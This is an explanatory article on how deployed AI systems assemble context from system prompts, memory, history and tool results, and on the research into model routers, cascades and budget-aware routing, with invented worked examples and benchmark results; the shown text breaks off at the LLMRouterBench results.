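# How model routing, memory, conversation history and tools shape what an AI system does

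## The parts of an AI system and how a request passes through them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing to set its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude contain at least one language model, along with software that stores past conversations, searches the web, screens for dangerous requests and sometimes chooses among several models. The answer the user sees depends on all of these parts.

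Here, the core model is the trained language model without any product built around it. The AI system is the combination of one or more models and the surrounding software that produces the answer a user sees. That software, called the application layer, assembles the model's input, runs its tools and filters its output. Developers can write their own application layer using an API, a programming interface that lets them send text to the model without going through the consumer product.

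People began calling AI products with several components "compound AI systems" in 2024, after an essay on the Berkeley AI Research blog introduced the name. Databricks' *What Are Compound AI Systems?* credits the blog with defining them as systems that tackle AI tasks by combining multiple interacting components. Matei Zaharia, of UC Berkeley and the data company Databricks, moderated a panel of researchers and people from AI companies at the *Compound AI Systems Workshop* the same year.

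### A model keeps nothing between calls

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

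$$p_m(a \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_m(a_t \mid c, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $m$ is the model, $a$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $c$ is the context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces that answer. Nothing from yesterday's conversation enters the formula unless someone has put it into $c$. The weights do not change while people use the model. Providers do cache recent input, but they do so to make the next call cheaper and faster.

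OpenAI's developer guide describes each text request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the application has to resend the earlier messages, which are the conversation history. In an example from Anthropic's API guide, the greeting "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 input tokens. When the developer then asks a short question, the second request comes to 30, because it also contains the greeting and the reply. OpenAI offers to store the conversation, so that the developer sends only an identifier in place of the earlier messages, but it still bills for all the earlier input tokens at every turn.

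The model receives whatever history the application sends, and Anthropic explicitly lets developers include "assistant" messages that Claude never wrote. Likewise, a model that takes over halfway through a conversation continues from another model's answers, which appear where its own would. The history cannot grow indefinitely, because each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one request. The input, the answer and any reasoning the model writes must all fit within it. When a conversation outgrows this window, the application must cut or summarise something.

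### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Is this medicine safe with the one I told you about?" "This medicine" is ibuprofen, which the user asked about for a sore knee a few minutes earlier in the same conversation. "The one I told you about" is warfarin, a blood thinner the user mentioned weeks ago in a different conversation. The user names neither drug in the question, and taking them together raises the risk of bleeding. The product in this example is invented, and real products order the steps differently, but each of its parts exists in products on the market.

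The application starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product places before the user's words. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps begins with one. It supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, and Anthropic's updates to it do not apply to the API. The same model can therefore receive quite different text depending on whether a question comes through an app or the API. One published example, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), opens with which version of Claude the user has selected and where else Claude is available. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt, for some chats with web search turned off. When the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about a passage missing from the published text, Claude replied that further blocks follow the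 core prompt, with notes on memory, rules for searching and instructions for creating files. Anthropic has not confirmed this description, which Claude gave of its own context, but it fits with the company's statement that unpublished versions exist.

Next, the application looks in its memory, the information it has kept from earlier conversations to add to later ones, and finds a note that the user takes warfarin. Whether such a note exists depends on how the product is designed. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 describe a setting that keeps topics such as health out of Claude's memory unless the user turns them on. OpenAI introduced a Health space in January 2026, and its *ChatGPT release notes* describe that space's conversations, files and memory as separate from the rest of ChatGPT. In either product, the model might receive an ordinary chat without the word "warfarin", and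 then the best available answer is to ask which medicine the user means.

The application adds the conversation history, which mentions ibuprofen, and then the new message. A safety classifier, a separate automated check that flags requests or answers as risky, screens the combined text. It lets the question about drug interactions through. If it had flagged the request, the application could have refused it or sent it to a different model.

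Next, a router picks which model will answer. In the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2025, the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it based the choice on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on usage signals, including when users switched models manually. Suppose the router in the example picks the reasoning model.

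That model first produces a tool call, which is a structured request to look up two drugs in a database of drug interactions, with their names as arguments. The model cannot perform the lookup itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the application's code or the provider's server runs the operation and returns the result, and the model receives only the tool's description and that result. The application then makes a second model call, sending everything it sent before plus the tool call and its result. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, the result goes in a message with the role "user" and includes an identifier that links it to the tool call.

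By this point the context consists of the following parts, in order.

| Part of the context | Where it came from | Text (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company behind the product | You are a careful assistant. Look up drug interactions before you answer questions about them. |
| Tool description | The company behind the product | Interaction lookup: takes two drug names and returns known interactions. |
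| Memory | An earlier conversation | The user takes warfarin every day. |
| Conversation history | This conversation, sent again | A question about ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the reply |
| New message | The user | Is this medicine safe with the one I told you about? |
| Tool call | The model, in its first call | Interaction lookup: ibuprofen, warfarin |
| Tool result | The application | Serious interaction: higher risk of bleeding. |

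The provider's software joins these parts into a single sequence of tokens, with markers between them. Only one row is the message the user has just typed. Models learn which rows take priority through training. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. Models can get worse at following this ranking, and OpenAI reported that the fast GPT-5 model had done so on its tests.

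The second call produces a warning about bleeding and advice to speak to a pharmacist. A final check screens the answer before the user sees it. Harder tasks repeat this loop many times. The program that runs a model as an agent is called a harness. It executes the tool calls, trims the context when it gets too long and controls when the loop ends. The developer may not see some of the looping. For example, when a developer enables web search on Claude, Anthropic runs the searches on its own servers, and a single request can trigger several searches before a response comes back.

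The screening steps affect what a published safety score means. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests for disallowed content that were run without system-level safeguards, to show the model's underlying behaviour. In production, OpenAI adds classifiers and an extra measure against graphic sexual content, a category in which the larger of the two new models had scored below its predecessor. The scores therefore describe the core model rather than the combination of model and filters that ChatGPT users encounter.

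### Routers, cascades, fallbacks and reasoning effort

A product can vary how much computing each request gets in several ways, which are easy to confuse from the outside. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) survey research on two of them, routing and cascading, in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*. A router chooses one model from the pool based on the request. A cascade tries a smaller model first, estimates the quality of its answer, and passes the request to a larger model if the answer looks poor. This bases the decision on an actual answer rather than a prediction from the request, but uses extra computing whenever an attempt fails. Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, in *Doing More with Less*, find that most current methods choose a model before generating an answer, which generally uses fewer resources. Production systems often combine routing and cascading.

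A fallback sends the request to another model because the first one was blocked, unavailable or over its usage limit, regardless of how difficult the question is. On ChatGPT's $200 plan, for instance, a user who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Users can reach some models only through a fallback. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant Mini for users who had reached their limit on the standard model, and left it out of the model selection menu.

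A single model can also vary its reasoning effort, meaning how much intermediate text it writes before it answers. The same weights produce both the quick reply and the slow one. Moslem and Kelleher class this as adaptive computation within one model, separate from routing. Routing and varying effort may look identical to a user, since with either one some questions get an answer at once and others after a pause.

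ChatGPT has moved some way from routing towards effort settings. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to merge the two models into one. In December 2025 it stopped automatically switching Free and Go users to the reasoning model, and in August 2026 it gave Plus and Pro subscribers an effort slider. OpenAI now says that, with GPT-6 selected, the four levels from Instant to Extra High all run on GPT-6 Sol, and the fifth, Pro, runs on GPT-6 Astra. The first four levels therefore set how long the same model reasons.

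A model's score can also depend on its reasoning effort setting. For the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings in deployment, because most use happens there, and dangerous capabilities at the highest, to get an upper bound. Both sets of results appear under the same model name, but neither describes the settings in between.

### A formula for the whole system

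Elementary probability puts these parts together. Let $x$ be the request and $c$ the context that the application builds around it. Let $r(m \mid x, c)$ be the probability that the router picks model $m$. Then the chance that the system gives answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x, c) = \sum_m r(m \mid x, c)\; p_m(a \mid c)$$

If a router always sends the same request to the same model, one $r$ equals 1 and the others equal 0. If a model has several effort settings, each setting counts as a separate $m$ because it gives a different distribution of answers.

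In an invented example, the fast model warns about bleeding 80% of the time when the warfarin note is in the context, and the reasoning model does so 96% of the time. If the router sends 70% of such requests to the fast model, the system warns in 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.96, or about 85% of cases. If the company raises the fast model's share to 90% to save money, the rate falls to about 82%. If the share stays at 70% but the memory note is removed, and the two models then mention bleeding only 10% and 20% of the time, the system's rate drops to 13%. Neither change alters the models' weights. The 85% is a blended score, meaning that more than one model contributed answers to it, and it is not the warning rate of either model.

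A cascade needs a different formula, because the choice of model depends on what the first one wrote. Let $s$ be the small model, $l$ the large one, and $\alpha(a)$ the probability that the quality check accepts answer $a$ from the small model. Then

$$P(a \mid x, c) = \alpha(a)\, p_s(a \mid c) + \Big(1 - \sum_b \alpha(b)\, p_s(b \mid c)\Big)\, p_l(a \mid c)$$

The sum over $b$ covers every answer the small model might give, so the bracket is the chance that the check rejects the first attempt. With the same two models and a check that never errs, the cascade would warn in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.96 of cases, which is over 99% and better than either model alone. A mixture can never beat its best member on a single request, but it can over many requests if the router sends each one to the model that handles it better. Real checks make mistakes, and a check that accepts good and bad answers at the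 same rate reduces the cascade to an ordinary mixture.

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, complained for about six weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for an hour. From then on, the bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the context at every turn, leaving the model with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The first change replaced one $p_m$ with another from the same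 weights, and the other two altered the context $c$. The API was unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights were unaffected too.

This is Anthropic's account of its own mistakes, and it mostly leaves out how large each effect was. The exception is the system prompt, on which Anthropic ran ablations, which are tests that remove one component or hold it fixed to see what changes. Weeks of testing before the release had found no harm. Afterwards, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

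## Choosing how a router picks a model

In the medicine example, the router sent the user's question to the reasoning model. The designer of such a router has to decide what it reads, what it predicts from that, and how it uses the prediction to choose a model.

### What the router reads and predicts

Some routers read only the newest message. "Is this medicine safe with the one I told you about?" then looks like a short everyday question, since it doesn't mention warfarin. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes everything a router could use: the query, information about the user, and the interaction so far, including other models' earlier answers. The paper's software library contains more than 16 routers, which differ partly in how much of this they read.

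The length of a message is a poor guide to its difficulty. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, point out that "Is this contract valid?" has four words but may require legal expertise, while pulling every email address out of a long document is simple. They suggest judging difficulty by the type of task, how much material the model must combine and how many constraints the answer must meet. They treat the stakes separately, because an easy question can still be dangerous to get wrong.

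Many routers first turn the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) instead gives the router the internal activations of a small language model that has read the query but not yet written anything. A router also needs information about each candidate model, such as its price, a written description or a record of its past results.

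Routers also differ in what they predict. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, distinguish routers that estimate whether each model's answer will be satisfactory, routers that estimate which of two models would answer better, and routers that predict a score on a continuous scale. A router that takes cost into account has to predict that too, because providers charge by the token and nobody knows how long an answer will be before the model has written it. In tests reported in *Scout Before You Route*, using each model's median answer length for each benchmark saved 12.2% compared with using one median per model. Predicting the length for each query saved 31.8%, even though the predictor did not know which benchmark the query came from.

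### The decision rule

Let $\hat q_m(x)$ be the predicted quality of model $m$'s answer to request $x$, and $\hat c_m(x)$ its predicted cost. The standard rule picks the model

$$m^*(x) = \arg\max_m \big[\hat q_m(x) - \lambda\, \hat c_m(x)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. At $\lambda = 0$ the router picks the best model regardless of cost, and at a very high $\lambda$ it always picks the cheapest. An operator with a quality target or a budget can adjust $\lambda$ on test queries until the router meets it. Varangot-Reille and colleagues also allow a hard limit on the cost of each query, which rules out any model that would exceed it.

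With only a small model $s$ and a large model $l$, the rule becomes a threshold on the predicted gain. The router picks the large model when

$$\hat q_l(x) - \hat q_s(x) > \lambda\,\big(\hat c_l(x) - \hat c_s(x)\big)$$

An invented workload has 600 easy and 400 hard queries. The small model costs 1 unit per query and answers 95% of the easy queries and 32.5% of the hard ones correctly. The large model costs 10 units and answers 97% and 79.5% correctly, a gain of 2 percentage points on easy queries and 47 on hard ones for 9 units of extra cost. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the threshold is 9 points, so easy queries should go to the small model and hard ones to the large model. If the large model's price then falls to 2 units, the threshold drops to 1 point and every query should go to the large model. If an engineer had fixed the threshold at the old prices, the router would keep sending easy queries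 to the small model.

Many descriptions of routing use a simpler rule, which sends each query to the cheapest model that meets a fixed quality threshold. Elbakoury and colleagues show how this rule can go wrong. Suppose upgrading one type of query raises its quality from 0.79 to 0.80, and upgrading another, at the same price, raises it from 0.81 to 1.00. With a threshold of 0.80, the router makes the first upgrade and skips the second, although the second improves quality 19 times as much.

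The predictions also have to vary with the query. In another of their examples, the small model is right 90% of the time, the large one 99%, and the router predicts 90% for the small model on every query. Those predictions are correct on average, but the router can't use them to choose which queries to send to the large model. To reach 98% accuracy, the operator must send it about 89% of queries. Even if the large model costs 25 times as much as the small one, this saves only about a tenth of the cost of using the large model for every query.

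A rule that optimises the total can also handle a small group of queries badly. If the small model fails on only 1% of traffic, but that 1% includes every question about a certain drug interaction, sending everything to the small model keeps 99% of the quality but gets all of those questions wrong. Elbakoury and colleagues propose a separate minimum quality for each group the operator wants to protect. This requires the operator to name the groups in advance and measure quality within each.

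### Fixed rules, classifiers and similar past queries

The simplest routers follow rules that engineers write by hand. A rule might send a request to the large model if it contains code, exceeds a certain length or comes from a user who has chosen a "thinking" mode. Such rules take almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why a request went to a particular model, but they fail on cases like the four-word contract question.

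To train a classifier instead, the developer collects typical queries, runs every candidate model on each one and scores the answers. The classifier, itself a small model, then learns to predict those scores from the query alone. Hybrid LLM, an early version built by Ding and colleagues in 2024, estimated the probability that a small model's answer would be as good as a large model's. A threshold on that probability determined how many queries the small model received. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, sending the small model 40% of queries caused no measurable drop in quality when the two models were Llama 2 7B and 13B. The drop was 10.3% when the small model was the much weaker FLAN-T5 800M.

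Later classifiers choose among more models and predict more useful quantities. Moslem and Kelleher describe IRT-Router, which uses a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each query's difficulty, then combines them into a probability of a right answer. BEST-Route chooses a model and how many answers to generate with it, then keeps the best one. *RouteLMT* (2026), a router for machine translation, predicts how much the large model would improve on the small one, which is the left side of the threshold rule.

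A router can also look up similar past queries instead of using a trained classifier. It computes the new query's embedding, finds the closest stored queries, averages how well each model did on them, and applies the decision rule to those averages. Using only the single closest query works badly, often worse than a random baseline, according to Varangot-Reille and colleagues. UniRoute, one of the methods in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, sorts queries into clusters beforehand and records each model's error rate in each cluster. At run time it finds the cluster nearest to the new query and picks the model with the lowest error rate after adjusting for cost. A developer can add a new model by running it on the stored queries, without retraining anything.

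Both lookup methods are limited because embeddings capture a query's topic better than its difficulty. "Why did you charge me twice" and "I see a duplicate payment" are both about billing, as Elbakoury and colleagues note, but the topic does not show whether the case is routine or a complicated dispute. Savings can also be small when the cheap models are weak. In one study cited by Varangot-Reille and colleagues, a router for writing database queries sent 81% of requests to GPT-4o and cut costs by a factor of only 1.1.

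### Human preferences and language models as routers

In *RouteLLM* (2024), Ong and colleagues trained a router on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They used 80,000 votes and 120,000 synthetic examples, according to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025). For each query, the router estimates the probability that the stronger of two models would win the vote, and it calls that model if the probability exceeds a threshold. The researchers tried four designs, including a ranking based on similar queries and a classifier built on Llama 3 8B. Elbakoury and colleagues report that, with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, the best router kept about 95% of GPT-4's score on a conversation benchmark while cutting costs by a factor of 3.66. On school mathematics, it kept 87% and cut costs by a factor of only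 1.49.

Votes are easy to collect and cover questions that have no single right answer. However, the decision rule depends on how much better the strong model's answer is, and votes only measure how often people prefer it. A strong model might win 70% of votes on one kind of query because its answers are slightly better organised, and 70% on another because the weak model's answers are wrong.

Later work used preferences in more specific ways. Prompt-to-Leaderboard trains a language model to produce a separate ranking of models for each prompt. Other routers learn what an individual user likes. Feng and colleagues compared routers with simulated users and with real people. A router that took the user into account ranked first in each setting, but the winning designs were different.

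Arch-Router, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, lets the operator state preferences in words. Its prompt contains policies such as "legal summaries go to this model", which the operator can change by editing the text. A developer can also prompt a small general-purpose model to label each request easy, medium or hard. At the illustrative prices that Elbakoury and colleagues use, each label costs about 11% as much as an average answer from the small model. The fine-tuned router in *RouterWorld* (2026) outputs a model's name directly. It was trained on examples to name the fastest model that answered correctly.

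*Router-R1* (2025) goes further and gives the language model that does the routing several turns. The router alternates between writing its own reasoning and calling other models, up to four times per query, and then combines their responses. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, teaches it to find correct answers at low cost. Because the router contributes to the answer, its own abilities affect the result. In Feng and colleagues' tests, routers with several rounds did not consistently beat those that made one choice, because the extra rounds often added cost and redundant information.

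### Cascades

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied cascading to commercial APIs. Their method uses training queries to choose a fixed order of models and a threshold for each. A small trained scorer uses the query and each model's answer to estimate whether the answer is reliable enough to clear that model's threshold. With 2023 models and prices, they reported that the method matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost.

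If the checker accepts a share $a$ of the small model's answers and each check costs $k$, the average cost per query is

$$C = c_s + k + (1-a)\,c_l$$

This is less than the cost of always calling the large model only if $a > (c_s + k)/c_l$. In the invented workload, if checks are free, the checker must accept more than 10% of the small model's answers.

The cascade's threshold for escalating also differs from the router's. Once the small model has answered, its call has already been paid for, so the cascade should compare the expected gain with the full price of the next call, $\lambda c_l$, plus the cost of any further checks. Elbakoury and colleagues found that using the price difference $\lambda(c_l - c_s)$ at this stage escalates too many queries.

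Much of the work since FrugalGPT has looked for better checks. AutoMix has the small model verify its own answer and avoids escalating queries that look unsolvable for any model. Moslem and Kelleher report that a model's stated confidence is a poor sign of whether it is right, and that classifiers trained on its internal activations do better. The probability that a model assigns to its own answer is also flawed as a check. It is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer tends to have a lower probability than a short one even when both are right. *RouteLMT* cites research in which rules learned from the uncertainty of individual tokens gave better results. In programming, a model can write its own tests and run its code against them, and the query escalates if too few pass.

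A cascade with a bad checker can look cheap while returning wrong answers. In one test that Elbakoury and colleagues report, a paid checker accepted answers it rated 90 or higher out of 100, and 80.56% of those were wrong. A simple program that compared answers with the source text accepted only 26.56% of first answers, but none of those were wrong. Such a program needs a source text, and many everyday questions come without one.

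Dekoninck and colleagues combined routing and cascading in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024). An ordinary cascade can only stop or move to the next model in line. Their method, cascade routing, can choose any model at each step, so it can skip the small model when a query looks hard. After each answer it updates its predictions and again picks the option with the highest predicted quality minus $\lambda$ times cost, using a separate $\lambda$ for each step. They proved that for any budget, some values of $\lambda$ make this strategy optimal, provided it breaks ties between equally good options at random in the right proportion. In practice, the results depend on how accurately quality is estimated, before the answer for routing and after it for cascading.

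### Routing each step of an agent's work under a budget

A cascade lowers the average cost, but the cost of a single query jumps whenever the small model fails. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) therefore describes cascades as poorly suited to strict budgets. Agents make budgeting even harder, because one task can take 20 or more model calls and each call builds on the text earlier calls left in the context. A cheap model's mistake at step 3 may still cause problems at step 15. Often the only feedback is whether the whole task succeeded.

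Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, built a router that chooses between a small and a large model at every step. It maximises the decision rule's objective summed over a whole task:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}(\text{success}) - \lambda \sum_t c(a_t)\Big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the model chosen at step $t$, and $\mathbf{1}(\text{success})$ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. To create training data, the researchers ran every task five times with each model alone. They called a task easy if the small model succeeded at least four times, hard if the small model was unreliable but the large one could succeed, and intractable if the large model failed every time. The router learned to use the small model throughout for easy and intractable tasks, since spending more on an intractable task only makes the failure more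 expensive. For each hard task, the researchers ran random mixtures of the two models and kept the cheapest run that succeeded.

The router first learned to imitate these runs, then improved through reinforcement learning. A bonus for solving hard tasks kept it from choosing the small model every time. On three benchmarks (scientific discovery, household instructions and programming with tools), it matched the success rate of always using the large model at a much lower cost. When the budget is strict, the software also blocks any choice that would exceed what remains. The router still worked under strict budgets, but it did not fully adapt its choices to different ones.

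Conversations with a fixed budget raise a similar problem. A router that considers each message separately may spend the budget on early questions and have only the weak model left for a difficult one later. *SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) calls this budget bankruptcy. In its simulated conversations of up to four turns, a router that imitated past choices ran out of budget in more than 31.8% of cases. SeqRoute, which takes the remaining budget as an input along with the conversation, kept the rate below 1%. It uses the same decision rule as a simple router, except that its quality term estimates the value of the whole remaining conversation.

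Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MeterRouter*, apply budgets to teams of agents. Their router adds one agent at a time, choosing its role, its model and which other agents' messages it reads, and checks the remaining budget after each agent runs. It matched the accuracy of the strongest multi-agent systems and cost 82% less than the strongest earlier router for such teams. Budgets like these apply to actual spending, which is known only after each call. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) uses the example of a developer with $100 a month for model calls. Its router weighs the chance that a call solves the current task against the later work the developer could no longer afford if the answer were unexpectedly long.

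### Why one sampled answer makes a poor label

Zhang and colleagues ran each task five times because a model that samples its tokens can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Many training sets for routers contain only one answer per model and query. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a small model answers a certain query correctly 60% of the time and a medium one 90% of the time, and the operator wants at least 85%, so only the medium model is good enough. If a developer runs each model once and labels the query with the cheapest model that got it right, the label will be "small" 60% of the time. A router that learns from many such queries will send them to the small model, which fails 40% of the time.

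Running each model several times and recording its success rate fixes this, but multiplies the number of runs needed to build the dataset. A remedy that needs no repeated runs is to drop the "best model" label and have the router predict each model's chance of success separately. Single outcomes are still noisy, but over many similar queries they average out to 60% and 90%, so the decision rule can choose correctly. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) also pools similar queries. It labels them by how the models perform across a cluster, and trains the router on a probability distribution over the models instead of a single winner. This works as long as the queries in a cluster are about equally hard for any given model.

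Recording only one answer per model can also exaggerate how much there is to gain from routing. Researchers often compare a router with an oracle that counts a query as solved if any model's recorded answer is right. If two models each have an independent 50% chance of answering any query correctly, the oracle would average 75%, but a router that picks one model per query would average only 50%. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, separated the oracle's score from what a router could achieve by drawing 30 answers per problem from each of three models. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) acknowledges that the routing opportunities it reports may depend on which answers the models happened to produce, and describes this limitation as common in the literature.

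Logs from a running product contain only the answer of the model that the router chose. If the router has always sent legal questions to the large model, the logs cannot show how the small one would have done. Some routers try other models on a small share of live traffic and learn from the results, though this makes some answers worse. Others correct statistically for how the old router chose models.

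### Comparing a router and a cascade on the same queries

The table compares these designs on the workload of 600 easy and 400 hard queries. The cascade's checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 70.0% | 1,000 |
| Large model only | 90.0% | 10,000 |
| Random split, 44% to the large model | 78.8% | 4,960 |
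| Router that always recognises difficulty | 88.8% | 4,600 |
| Router that misjudges a fifth of each class | 85.3% | 4,960 |
| Cascade | 89.1% | 4,100 plus 1,000 checks |
| Hard queries to the large model, cascade for easy ones | 91.0% | 5,410 plus 600 checks |

The perfect router answers 570 easy queries correctly with the small model and 318 hard ones with the large model. If the router misclassifies a fifth of each class, 80 hard queries go to the small model, which answers only 26 of them correctly. Another 120 easy queries go to the large model, and this raises the total cost by 1,080 while adding about two correct answers. This imperfect router still does much better than a random split at the same cost.

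In the cascade, the small model answers all 1,000 queries and gets 700 right. The checker accepts 630 of those along with 60 wrong answers. The other 310 queries go to the large model, which gets about 261 right, for a total of about 891. The cascade beats the perfect difficulty router because the checker evaluates individual answers. It keeps 117 right answers that the small model gave to hard queries and catches 24 of the small model's 30 mistakes on easy ones. The cascade costs no more than the perfect router as long as each check costs at most half as much as a small-model answer. Combining routing and cascading (last row) beats the large model alone at little more than half the cost, but it requires a router that always classifies difficulty correctly.

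These figures assume that the checker and the large model make their mistakes independently within each class. But the queries the small model gets wrong may also be harder for the large one. If the large model scored 10 percentage points lower on the 310 escalated queries, the cascade's score would fall to 86.0%.

Elbakoury and colleagues observed this effect in a test on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Their cascade started with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and escalated to GPT-6.1 Sol if a second call to Luna rejected the first answer. Sol was right on 97.88% of all problems but on only 94.12% of those that the check rejected. The cascade still matched Sol's overall accuracy, with 97.95%, at 2.19 times lower cost. The saving would have appeared to be 2.70 times if the cost of checking had been left out. On 2,500 fresh problems, a trained router that read only the question did no better than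 randomly splitting the problems between the models at the same cost. School mathematics is hard for such a router because both models get nearly everything right and little in the question indicates when the cheaper one will be wrong.

### Delay

A router that decides before any model answers adds only its own running time. *AgentRouter* (2026) measured the added time on agent tasks of 4 to 12 steps, using older models such as GPT-4o. RouteLLM added 3 milliseconds per step, a budget-aware router added 8, and a FrugalGPT cascade added 48. The cascade figure almost certainly excludes the time a second model needs to write its answer, which is usually the longest part of the wait in a cascade.

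Suppose that in the invented workload the small model takes 2 seconds, a check half a second and the large model 10 seconds. The cascade then averages 5.6 seconds per query, compared with 10 for the large model alone. But while 690 queries take only 2.5 seconds, the other 310 take 12.5, and most of those are hard. A cascade also interferes with streaming, where the user starts reading while the model is still writing. If the checker needs the complete answer, the product cannot show any of it until the check is over.

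The way a developer measures speed can change which model a router picks. Moslem and Kelleher describe CRE-Router, a router that counts delay against a model when choosing. Two models that produce tokens at the same pace score the same on time per token, even if one writes longer answers and keeps the user waiting longer. When the researchers measured the time to the complete answer instead, the router made materially different choices.

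## Checking whether a router beats a single model

A router is one more component to train, run and keep up to date. It is worth having only if it does better than the simplest alternative, sending everything to one good model. Whether it does better depends heavily on what the tester compares it with.

### Random choice, the best single model and the oracle

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each router with three baselines. The lowest is a random router, which draws a model from the pool for each query. A router that can't beat it has learned nothing useful about the queries.

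The random baseline is most informative when it costs the same as the router. An operator who splits queries randomly between two models can reach any point on the straight line between them in a plot of accuracy against cost. In the invented workload from the previous section, a random split costing 4,600 units scores 78%. A router with the same cost and score saves money only because it uses the small model more often.

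LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, a test by a company whose software connects applications to many models, includes a control of this kind. It shuffles which queries go to which of three Gemini models while keeping the cost the same. LiteLLM tested two of its own routers. Both saved about 58%, but only one did significantly better than the shuffled control. That router, which chooses a model based on the query's meaning, got 82 of 90 exact-match questions right. The other, which scores complexity by fixed rules, got 71 right.

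The second baseline is the best single model, the one with the highest average accuracy across all the test datasets. Li and colleagues choose it after seeing the test results, which favours it slightly, because an operator has to choose from earlier results.

The oracle also chooses in hindsight, picking for each query the cheapest model that answered correctly, if there is one. Adding models inflates its score because each one adds another chance of a lucky answer. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the best of 20 small models in LLMRouterBench scored 59.3% and the oracle 97.0%. But if 20 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. Li and colleagues also report a more attainable target, the dataset oracle. It uses whichever model did best on each dataset as a whole, so it needs to recognise only the type of question.

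### Measures of gain, gap and saving

Let $A(r,d)$ be the accuracy of router $r$ on dataset $d$, and let $b$ be the best single model and $o$ the oracle. Over a set of datasets $D$, Li and colleagues define the router's gain over the best single model and its gap to the oracle as

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left(\frac{A(r,d)}{A(b,d)} - 1\right) \qquad \text{Gap} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\left(1 - \frac{A(r,d)}{A(o,d)}\right)$$

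The gain is relative within each dataset, so a rise from 10% to 20% on a very hard dataset counts as 100%, while a rise from 80% to 88% counts as 10%. When cost matters too, the measure is instead the router's average accuracy divided by the best single model's, which gives hard datasets less influence.

Most routers have a setting that trades accuracy for cost. To find the cost saved at equal accuracy, the tester takes the cheapest setting $\theta^\dagger$ at which the router is at least as accurate as the best single model, and computes

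$$\text{Saving} = 1 - \frac{\text{Cost}(\theta^\dagger)}{\text{Cost}(b)}$$

In the invented workload, the large model is the best single model. Suppose each check in a cascade costs half a unit. Sending hard queries to the large model and running a cascade on the easy ones then scores 91.0% for 5,710 units, which is a 1.1% relative gain in accuracy over the large model at 43% lower cost. The plain cascade scores 89.1% for 4,600 units. It costs less than half as much as the large model, but its accuracy is 0.9 points lower, so it has no saving at equal accuracy.

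The Pareto frontier avoids this problem. One arrangement dominates another if it is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The frontier is the set of arrangements that no other arrangement dominates, which here are the small model alone, the plain cascade and the combined arrangement. The large model alone is not on it, because the combined arrangement is cheaper and more accurate. The choice among the three is up to the operator, who knows what an extra right answer is worth.

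None of these measures covers waiting time. On a benchmark of tool use, Li and colleagues found two models with similar accuracy and cost, but one took about 262 seconds and the other 32.

### Results from LLMRouterBench

LLMRouterBench, from January 2026, covers 21 datasets and 33 models. It stores about 392,000 answers, so anyone can test a new router without paying to run the models again. The researchers trained each router on 70% of the queries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with five random splits.

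One part of the benchmark uses 13 flagship models of 2025 on ten datasets. GPT-5 was the best single model.

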